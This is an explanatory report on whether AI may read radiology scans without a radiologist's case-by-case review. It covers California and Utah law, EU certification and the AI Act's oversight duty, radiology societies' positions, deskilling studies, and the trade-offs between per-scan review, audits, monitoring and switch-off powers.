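The bill's requirements for assisted reading became weaker as it went through the legislature. An early version would have banned AI that replaced professional judgement. The April version instead required that no clinical decision rest solely on an AI's output, and that a licensed professional exercise independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output. By July the rule on decisions resting solely on AI had gone, and the bill only required hospitals to preserve the professional's ability to exercise judgement. An earlier analysis by the Medical Board of California lists civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but its analysis of the July text does not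 mention them.

If a radiologist signed 200 AI drafts in a day without really looking at the images, the hospital would have broken the law under the April text, but it may not have under the final one, as long as the radiologist was free to disagree. Some summaries miss this difference. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) tells clients that the law requires steps to ensure that the provider "exercises" judgement, but Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) describes a duty to preserve the provider's ability to exercise it.

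The bill's sponsor, the California Nurses Association, had wanted clinicians to make the decisions themselves, which it called "human in command", and warned against their merely signing off on AI's decisions. California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) lists the California Radiological Society on the other side, in a coalition that objected to having to review the legality of tools already in use, including imaging software. Some radiologists may not want the law to protect their role if it means proving that they exercised judgement on every scan.

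On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have barred employers from retaliating against workers for relying on an AI's output or refusing to, and required a notice telling workers they could override it. The bill would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing in court that a clinician's failure to override the AI broke the causal link between it and the harm. Newsom objected that the labour commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge them. Azra Bihorac notes in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that Newsom didn't address the liability clause.

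From January, California hospitals must let their radiologists overrule the AI, but AB 1979 doesn't specifically protect a radiologist whose manager thinks they do it too often. Hospitals can easily count overrides, so this gap could matter a lot.

### Utah: what counts as a review

On November 24, 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published draft legislation for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts under an approved protocol, and a provider checks afterwards. An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses or treatment decisions without meaningful review.

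To count as meaningful, a review must happen before the patient gets the result. A licensed provider has to assess that particular output for that particular patient and be free to change or reject it. The draft excludes five practices:

- spot checks that cover only some outputs
- checks made once the patient already has the result
- confirming merely that the software ran or that someone filled in the form
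- arrangements in which each output takes effect by default and the clinician has to step in to stop it
- review by a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output

The MASAI trial should meet this definition, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram before the woman got a result. Re-reading 7,500 of the mammograms an AI has cleared would not, because it covers only a sample. At the Singapore clinic where a radiologist reports each X-ray within a day of the AI clearing it, the radiologist's check would often come too late. That arrangement could meet the definition only if the family doctor's own judgement of the AI's output counted as the review.

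The last exclusion could even apply to ordinary assisted reading. Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. If a regulator thought that was too short, the software would legally count as autonomous, even though two radiologists had read every mammogram.

The definition of meaningful review covers only procedure, so a radiologist who takes ample time over every scan meets it even if most of their overrides of the AI are wrong.

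Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement between the company and the state, and the agreement couldn't waive malpractice liability. Whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician's review, including its developer, could be sued as a health care provider. Utah already uses such agreements. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three pilots announced in October, none of them in radiology. In one, for prescription refills, clinicians first review each decision before it reaches the patient. In later phases, they review decisions only afterwards. An imaging company could propose the same sequence, though Utah can't waive FDA rules.

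In March 2026 an Iowa House panel advanced a bill to license providers of AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without human supervision, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026).

### Europe: a certificate and then national rules

In the European Union, an independent organisation called a notified body checks most diagnostic software before its maker can apply the CE mark and sell it. Approval covers a stated purpose, as it does in the United States. Unlike US regulators, notified bodies have certified products to report normal scans without a radiologist, including ChestLink and, since September 2026, Vara's breast screening software.

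A hospital also has to follow its country's radiation law. A 2013 EU directive requires every medical use of radiation to take place under a practitioner's clinical responsibility, which includes evaluating the result. Britain wrote these rules into its own law before leaving the EU, and Nash and colleagues conclude that a human must sign each report there. Another country might let a doctor take responsibility for the protocol under which software clears normal scans, rather than sign each report. MRI and ultrasound use no ionising radiation, so these laws don't apply to them.

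Screening programmes add their own rules. Germany's has long required double reading of mammograms. The CE mark doesn't change that requirement, so Vara's software could clear mammograms there on its own only if the programme changed its rules.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will require human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software. Makers will have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, guard against automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Sheppard's *Healthy AI* gives August 2027 as the deadline for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. On either timetable, the duty doesn't yet apply to radiology software.

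### Can monitoring a programme count as oversight?

Once the AI Act's duty of human oversight applies, European screening programmes will need to know whether someone has to look at each scan. A programme could argue that its staff oversee the AI by auditing samples, watching its scores for drift and switching it off when something goes wrong. The Act partly supports that argument, because it requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Vara's monitoring system, which returns a site to human reading when its signals move outside set limits, fits the requirement that people be able to stop the AI.

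But the Act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. They can't reverse a mistaken "normal" report if nobody has looked at it. A programme could partly meet this requirement by letting staff pull any woman's mammogram for a human reading, for example when she has reported a lump. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that is enough.

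Under Utah's draft, neither auditing a sample of cases nor checking them later counts as review. In California, monitoring the AI would not be enough, because it would still be performing a licensed function independently.

The two kinds of oversight also catch different errors. A radiologist who reviews each scan can catch a single missed cancer, which monitoring will never do, but may not notice that the AI has been getting slightly worse for months. Monitoring can reveal a sudden shift across thousands of scans. If a law accepts only review of each scan, and hospitals treat that review as a substitute for monitoring, patients lose some protection.

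### What radiologists' own organisations say

In 2020 the heads of the American College of Radiology and RSNA, Howard Fleishon and Bruce Haffty, asked the FDA to hold off on creating a route for autonomous AI in radiology, including software that only identifies normal scans. According to Ridley's summary of their letter, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they argued that algorithms often performed poorly across different populations and that nobody had a reliable way to ensure their accuracy over time. They wanted AI to be as safe and effective as the physicians it replaced, including at using context and spotting secondary findings.

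They made one exception. Software could look for undiagnosed chronic conditions, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, on scans done for other reasons and send the results directly to the care team. Radiologists often notice these conditions, but the findings get buried in their reports.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and put to the College's council in 2026, asks practices to test software on their own patients, log overrides, watch for drift and decide who can switch a product off. It includes the programme-level monitoring that the 2020 letter described as missing, but as an addition to human reading. It recommends that only a qualified end-user work with the software, meaning a licensed physician who could do the same reading without it and can judge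 whether its output is right.

The parameter is stricter than the letter on one point. It advises against passing on or permanently storing AI output unless a physician has included it in the usual report, which seems to rule out sending osteoporosis findings straight to the care team. It also holds practices and their physicians responsible for the care they give with AI, whereas the AMA wants hospitals and vendors to carry more of the liability.

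The parameter isn't law, and the College cautions against using it in lawsuits. Courts have treated such documents in different ways. Iowa's Supreme Court refused in 2013 to accept an earlier College standard as a national rule on who may perform a procedure, but an Arizona judge wrote in 2003 that specialty guidelines can help determine what a doctor owes a patient. If a hospital let AI report alone and was sued over it, the plaintiff would probably cite this parameter.

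The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has published separate position statements on autonomous and generative AI. Its president, John Slavotinek, said AI could free up specialists and end backlogs, but asked members to supervise it closely, with "continuous oversight", according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*. "Continuous oversight" could mean oversight by a physician who can judge each output, as in the American parameter, or monitoring a system that works alone.

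### What would have to change

In the United States, the FDA could act first by authorizing a product intended to report some scans without a radiologist. Later products could then claim equivalence to it and use the quicker 510(k) route. For mammograms, the government would also have to change the rule that a physician interprets each one.

State law would still be an obstacle to AI working alone in places like California. The Medicare agency's November 2026 roadmap for clinical AI favours a single national standard and a new FDA approval process that might override differing state requirements. It also suggests judging AI by whether it is "better than today", according to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*. AI alone could meet that standard much more easily than one of near-perfection, but the roadmap is not binding. Senator Bill Cassidy's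 draft PATIENT AI Act would have Medicare test payment for AI that performs a clinical function by itself, which could replace the lost interpretation fee.

Europe needs fewer steps because certified products are already on sale there. The remaining decisions belong mostly to health ministries and screening programmes. They would have to let a doctor take responsibility for a protocol instead of signing each scan, and change the rules on how many people read a mammogram.

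Regulators on both sides would also have to decide how many misses are acceptable. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that "we don't know the answer" to how accurate software must be for high-risk uses. A programme could start by requiring that the AI miss no more cancers among the scans it clears than two radiologists would, but checking this would take very large audits or years of follow-up.

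The first lawful routine use of AI alone in the United States will therefore probably be a narrow one, such as reading normal chest X-rays from workplace health checks. Few of those patients are ill, the federal mammography law doesn't apply, and an employer rather than Medicare would often pay.

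## How radiologists' work, training and responsibility would change

If software is allowed to report some scans alone, a hospital must decide which work to leave with its radiologists. The best-known proposal comes from Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard AI researcher who co-wrote the study of how AI affected 140 chest X-ray readers, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research. In a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, they argued for what they call role separation, in which AI and radiologists do separate parts of the job instead of working together on the same reading.

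### Who reads first, and who reads what

RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three models, which Rajpurkar and Topol expect hospitals to mix:

- **AI first:** software does the opening work, such as collecting relevant history from the patient's records, and a radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist interprets the scan, and software does what follows, such as condensing the findings into a short summary with recommendations.
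- **Case allocation:** AI handles some scans by itself, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. This is a division of cases.

According to Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, Rajpurkar and Topol prefer case allocation and see three ways to do it. AI can screen out normal scans, as in autonomous triage. A risk score can determine how many radiologists read each scan, as in the MASAI trial. Or software can route each scan by its complexity, which is close to what Agarwal and colleagues worked out in theory for chest X-rays.

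The other two models may save time without improving accuracy. If software only gathers records or writes up findings, the radiologist still does all the interpreting, so a hospital whose AI reads scans more accurately than its radiologists doesn't benefit from that accuracy.

Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* notes that Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But he and Topol don't recommend full automation, and they want pilot programmes and independent certification first. Rajpurkar said the real turning point would come when AI could do a senior trainee's range of tasks, and that "we're not there yet". AI report drafting has advanced quickly since then, as Mosaic's models show, but radiologists still review the drafts.

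The main objection, from Aristidou's *Reconfiguring work* (2026), is that hospital tasks depend on each other too much to separate cleanly. Aristidou, a management researcher at University College London, cites hospital studies in which handing software even a narrow task, such as outlining the organs that radiotherapy should avoid, changed who was accountable and how staff coordinated. New checks can also use up the time the software saves.

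This could happen when a radiologist compares a new scan with an earlier one. Suppose AI clears a patient's chest X-ray this year and nobody looks at it. Next year the patient has a cough, and the radiologist who compares the two X-rays has to read both, without a colleague's report on the first. The objection is stronger for scans of hospital patients, where each scan informs the reading of the next, than for screening mammograms, where the reader makes the same yes-or-no decision every time.

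### Three job descriptions for 2035

Separating the roles of radiologists and AI doesn't settle how many radiologists a hospital would need or on what terms it would employ them. In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026), Beger, Korchi and Agten each independently wrote a job description for 2035 from the same template, and they disagree on both questions. Beger works on AI at the scanner maker GE HealthCare, and the other two are radiologists.

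| | Korchi | Beger | Agten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scans | AI works as a co-pilot | AI drafts reports and radiologists validate them | AI reports alone and people audit it |
| Number of radiologists | Grows with demand | Falls | Falls, and the profession splits |
| Contact with patients | More | More | Rare for the auditors |
| Job security | Strong | Strong for those who keep a job | High at the top, low at the bottom |

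All three expect AI to do most of the routine work and a radiologist to remain accountable for it. Agten expects the profession to split into three groups. A few well-paid specialists would handle the hardest cases and govern the AI. A second group would do hands-on work, such as ultrasound and guiding needles. The third would be a large remote workforce that checks AI reports at high volume for little more than a trainee's pay.

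Korchi and Beger differ mainly over whether demand will grow faster than output per radiologist. If caseloads keep rising by about 3.5 percent a year, there will be 36 percent more scans in 2035 than in 2026, so the number of radiologists needed will fall only if each reads over 36 percent more. That is plausible, because Mosaic already claims gains of 27 to 31 percent from AI-drafted reports alone. But adoption is slow. In the Royal College of Radiologists' census for 2025, only 11 percent of British departments used AI to draft reports, the use most likely to cut workload, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*.

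Near-term forecasts support Korchi. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which models the job task by task, concludes that AI is unlikely to put radiologists out of work within five years, though it will slow the growth in demand for them. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *This job has become the ultimate case study* that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5 percent more radiology jobs by 2034, compared with 3 percent more across all occupations. Neither forecast gives much indication of what would happen if AI could report most routine scans without review.

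The job descriptions are the opinions of three people, two of whom have a stake in the outcome. Beger's employer sells imaging AI, and Korchi holds shares in more than a dozen companies, many of them in imaging. Agten, who wrote the bleakest description, declares no conflicts of interest. When the three published their versions online, some readers objected that mandatory sign-off by radiologists would prevent the audit workforce Agten describes from forming. Mandatory sign-off seems at least as likely to create that workforce, because a hospital that needs a signature on every report has a reason to pay as little as possible for each one.

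### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

Radiologists who mostly check AI reports may gradually get worse at reading scans without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI marks suspicious spots on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was used. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The share of examinations in which they found at least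 one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

The comparison was not randomised. Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

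Critics whom Margondai and colleagues cite also note that two other measures didn't fall significantly. The point is fair for advanced adenomas, which stayed level, but weaker for the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell by a fifth, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the doctors lost anything, it was probably the habit of searching for small growths.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI,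 then to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate had returned to its starting level, so using AI had neither lastingly improved their skill nor harmed it.

The Norwegian trial's margin of error rules out a fall as large as the Polish one among experienced doctors. But its measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could miss a decline in finding small ones. AI also hadn't helped these doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Polish result is therefore a reason to test for skill loss, but it doesn't prove that skill loss happens.

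There is even less evidence from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched across medicine and found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight trainees score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request, and with AI always on. That design can show how AI affects a reading, but not whether months of using it make trainees worse at reading without it. Despite the limited research, 88 percent of doctors in an American Medical Association survey were worried about losing skills, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*.

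### Learning to read when AI clears the normal scans

AI may harm trainees more than experienced radiologists, because trainees might never learn to read an X-ray and would then have no earlier skill to recover. Beger and colleagues cite a distinction between losing a skill, never acquiring it, and learning it wrongly from an AI's mistakes. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that losing a skill is the easiest of these to reverse, at least in principle, because a hospital can restore the practice that the software replaced.

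How much practice trainees would lose depends on the type of scan. In tests of autonomous triage in hospitals and primary care, software correctly cleared 8 to 18.5 percent of chest X-rays, so trainees would still see most of them. They would lose far more practice in breast screening. If AI cleared 57 percent of mammograms, the share that Vara's software tagged as normal in PRAIM, trainees would see mammograms from only 430 of every 1,000 women. Cancer would be more than twice as common in that group, at about 14 cases per 1,000 women instead of six. That might help trainees learn to spot cancer faster, but they would see fewer of the normal mammograms from which they learn what they can safely ignore.

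Aristidou argues that hospitals should keep some routine work for trainees. This conflicts with getting the most accurate readings today, because AI tends to improve trainees' accuracy the most. In the experiments with planted errors, inexperienced readers were also the most easily misled. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, explains that hospitals can't simply accept trainees' dependence on AI, because a radiologist can't safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong.

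One remedy is to have trainees read each scan before they see the AI's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of AI for lung nodules on CT, found that reading first added an average of about 78 seconds per scan, though that estimate is uncertain. At 20 scans a day, that would add about 26 minutes. Trainees could also read stored scans that the AI had cleared, mixed with known cancers, and the hospital could use their readings in its audit of the AI. Trainees would miss more than experts, so the audit couldn't rely on them alone.

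A shortage of well-trained radiologists would also make it harder to test future AI systems. Expert panels set the reference standard in many studies. If their members had learned from AI-marked scans, they would probably share some of the AI's mistakes and count them as correct. Radiologists trained this way would also be less useful as second readers, because a second reader helps most when their errors differ from the first reader's.

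### The case for ending review of every scan

The best argument for ending case-by-case review is that it harms some patients if AI alone is more accurate than a radiologist who reviews its output. In the intussusception study, the AI alone flagged 17 more of the 49 sick children than the average reader using it did. If a hospital kept the reader because families found a doctor reassuring, their children would get a less accurate test.

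Reviewing a strong AI's output is also awkward. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says that the radiologist has to pick out the rare wrong answer from a stream of mostly correct ones. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* also reports him saying that doctors ignore about half of the automatic warnings in electronic records. A radiologist who ignored AI output as often would lose much of its benefit.

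This argument holds only if the AI is the better reader at the hospital in question and review has no other benefit worth the lost accuracy. AI was the better reader in the prostate and brain tumour experiments, but not in every fracture study. Its accuracy in an experiment may also not carry over to a hospital, as happened with Google's system in its silent run in London.

The value of a radiologist's review also depends on which scans the radiologist reads. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists reviewed the mammograms that AI flagged and spared more than 2,000 healthy women a recall. The argument for using AI alone therefore fails for flagged mammograms, at least at the threshold used in that study.

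The case for letting AI read alone is much stronger for mammograms that it calls normal. In PRAIM, radiologists found only about one cancer in every 5,800 of these. At two readings of about 16 seconds each, that took them roughly 50 hours per cancer. They also recalled about 67 healthy women for every cancer they found. A health service with patients waiting five weeks for a report might well do more good by spending those hours on clearing that backlog. That assumes the software keeps working as it did in the study, and one reason for review is that it might not.

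### The case for keeping it

When a radiologist keeps making the same mistake, it affects only that radiologist's patients, and a colleague often catches it. A widely used AI would repeat its mistake at every site, and a second copy of it would miss the same cancers. Vara says its software handles 250,000 German screenings a month, which would include about 1,500 cancers. If it cleared mammograms without a radiologist and always missed one uncommon type of tumour that made up 1 percent of those cancers, it would miss about 180 women with cancer a year. Across 130 sites the size of those in PRAIM, that is one or two women per site a year, too few for any site to notice.

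The example is invented, but it is consistent with PRAIM's results, in which about 1.6 percent of the cancers found at screening were in mammograms tagged as normal. Radiologists looking at every scan would catch some of these tumours straight away. Without those radiologists, a national registry would have to group interval cancers by tumour type and wait a year or more for the pattern to appear.

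People often use "human oversight" to mean several safeguards with different purposes. Reviewing each scan, for example, does little to reveal drift, so drift requires a different safeguard.

| Safeguard | What people do | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of each scan | A radiologist judges every scan before the patient gets the result | A single missed cancer | Can replace correct AI answers with wrong ones |
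| Audit | Radiologists re-read a sample of cleared scans | A high average miss rate | Helps few of the patients outside the sample |
| Monitoring | Staff track AI scores, recalls and cancers found | A sudden change, such as after a scanner upgrade | Can miss a rare type of tumour |
| Power to switch off | A named person returns the site to human reading | Nothing by itself, but it limits further harm | Needs enough radiologists to take over |

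The last three together could replace review of scans that AI clears with high confidence, but only where they are in place. Beger and colleagues report that most radiology departments lack the staff and infrastructure to monitor their AI properly. The American College of Radiology has set up an AI registry and is considering an accreditation programme, which might help smaller hospitals. Until a hospital has working monitoring, its patients depend mostly on radiologists' review for protection.

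Staffing would also limit the power to switch the AI off. If AI clears 57 percent of a site's mammograms and the site cuts its radiologists in proportion, those who remain would each have 2.3 times as many mammograms to read on the day the AI stops. Neighbouring sites could help if one scanner caused the problem, but not if a faulty update hit every site at once. A programme that drops human review would therefore have to pay for spare radiologists who read enough mammograms to stay competent, which would use up part of the savings.

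### Who answers for a miss

Supporters of review also argue that patients should have someone to hold responsible. The chair of the American College of Radiology's board says accountability will help keep radiologists necessary, along with judgement and communication with patients and other doctors. But a radiologist's signature does little for patients if the radiologist had no real chance to find the mistake. In Agten's scenario for 2035, the specialists who govern the AI have the most control over its errors, while the auditors check its reports at speed for low pay. Holding the auditors responsible for those errors would be unfair and would do little to prevent more of them.

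It would make more sense to hold each party responsible for what it controls. A radiologist would answer for carelessly overriding the AI, a hospital for ignoring signs of drift, and a developer for software that performs worse than the developer promised. For scans that AI clears alone, a named doctor could answer for the threshold, the audits and the decision to switch the AI off, where the law allows it.

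If a programme accepts two missed cancers per 10,000 cleared women, some cancers can be missed even when everyone follows the rules. A woman can argue that a radiologist who overlooked her cancer was careless, but she might have no such claim if the AI cleared her because her score fell below an approved threshold. A programme that drops radiologists' review should therefore probably agree in advance to compensate such women without proof of fault.

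### What to tell patients

Patients should know before the scan if software alone may issue the result. Aristidou notes that people still expect a human to have authority over clinical decisions even when AI performs well, so patients who aren't told will probably assume that a doctor read the scan.

Patients also need to know how often the software is wrong and how that compares with radiologists. A letter to a woman with a low AI score could use the Norwegian screening data. About nine in 10,000 such women develop cancer before their next screening even when two radiologists read the mammograms, and screening with AI alone would miss another one or two per 10,000. Giving only the second figure would make a normal result seem safer than it is.

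Offering a human reading on request respects people who don't want AI alone, but many might ask for one. In RBMA's survey, 84 percent of older Americans wanted only a doctor's review. If a similar share asked for a radiologist, the programme would save very little reading.

Deciding what to tell patients when a radiologist dismisses an AI flag is harder. In the NHS evaluation, the arbitrators dismissed flags for about 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer. Telling them all would have worried the healthy women, and many would have asked for the tests that the arbitrators had decided against. But keeping the flag on file without telling the patient is hard to defend if she is later found to have cancer. A reasonable compromise would be to explain before screening that radiologists often overrule the software, and to give women their full record if they ask.

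### Places with no radiologist

The debate about review assumes that a radiologist is available. Nancy Pham, a Stanford neuroradiologist, told a 2025 conference that imaging is growing faster than the world's supply of radiologists, as Keen reports. In a clinic with an X-ray machine and nobody trained to interpret the images, AI alone can be useful without outperforming a radiologist, as long as it does better than a nurse or general doctor, or better than no reading at all. In the Spanish emergency study, AI found more of the abnormal chest X-rays than emergency physicians did, though fewer than the expert radiologist.

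Tuberculosis screening is the clearest example of where AI could be used alone. In 2021 the World Health Organization accepted that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for the disease. A laboratory test can then confirm or rule out tuberculosis in the people the software flags, so a false alarm does little harm. AI alone is harder to justify when confirming a disease requires a day's journey to a CT scanner, or when there is no treatment nearby.

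Radiologists in countries with shortages don't necessarily want AI to work alone. In *Perceptions and attitudes towards AI among trainee and qualified radiologists*, a survey at South African training hospitals, 89 percent of respondents rejected the idea that AI could independently diagnose every disease on every kind of scan. That doubt is reasonable, but a rural clinic may need AI to answer only one or two questions. A bigger practical concern is that developers may have tested the software on newer machines and different patients, and the clinic has no radiologist to notice if it fails.

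A few radiologists could still help many clinics by reading remotely. Suppose a region takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year and its one radiologist can read 10,000. Reading every fifth X-ray would catch at most a fifth of the disease. If an AI ranked all the X-rays by suspicion and the top 9,000 contained 90 percent of the disease, the radiologist could read those and a random sample of 1,000 others to check what the AI was missing.
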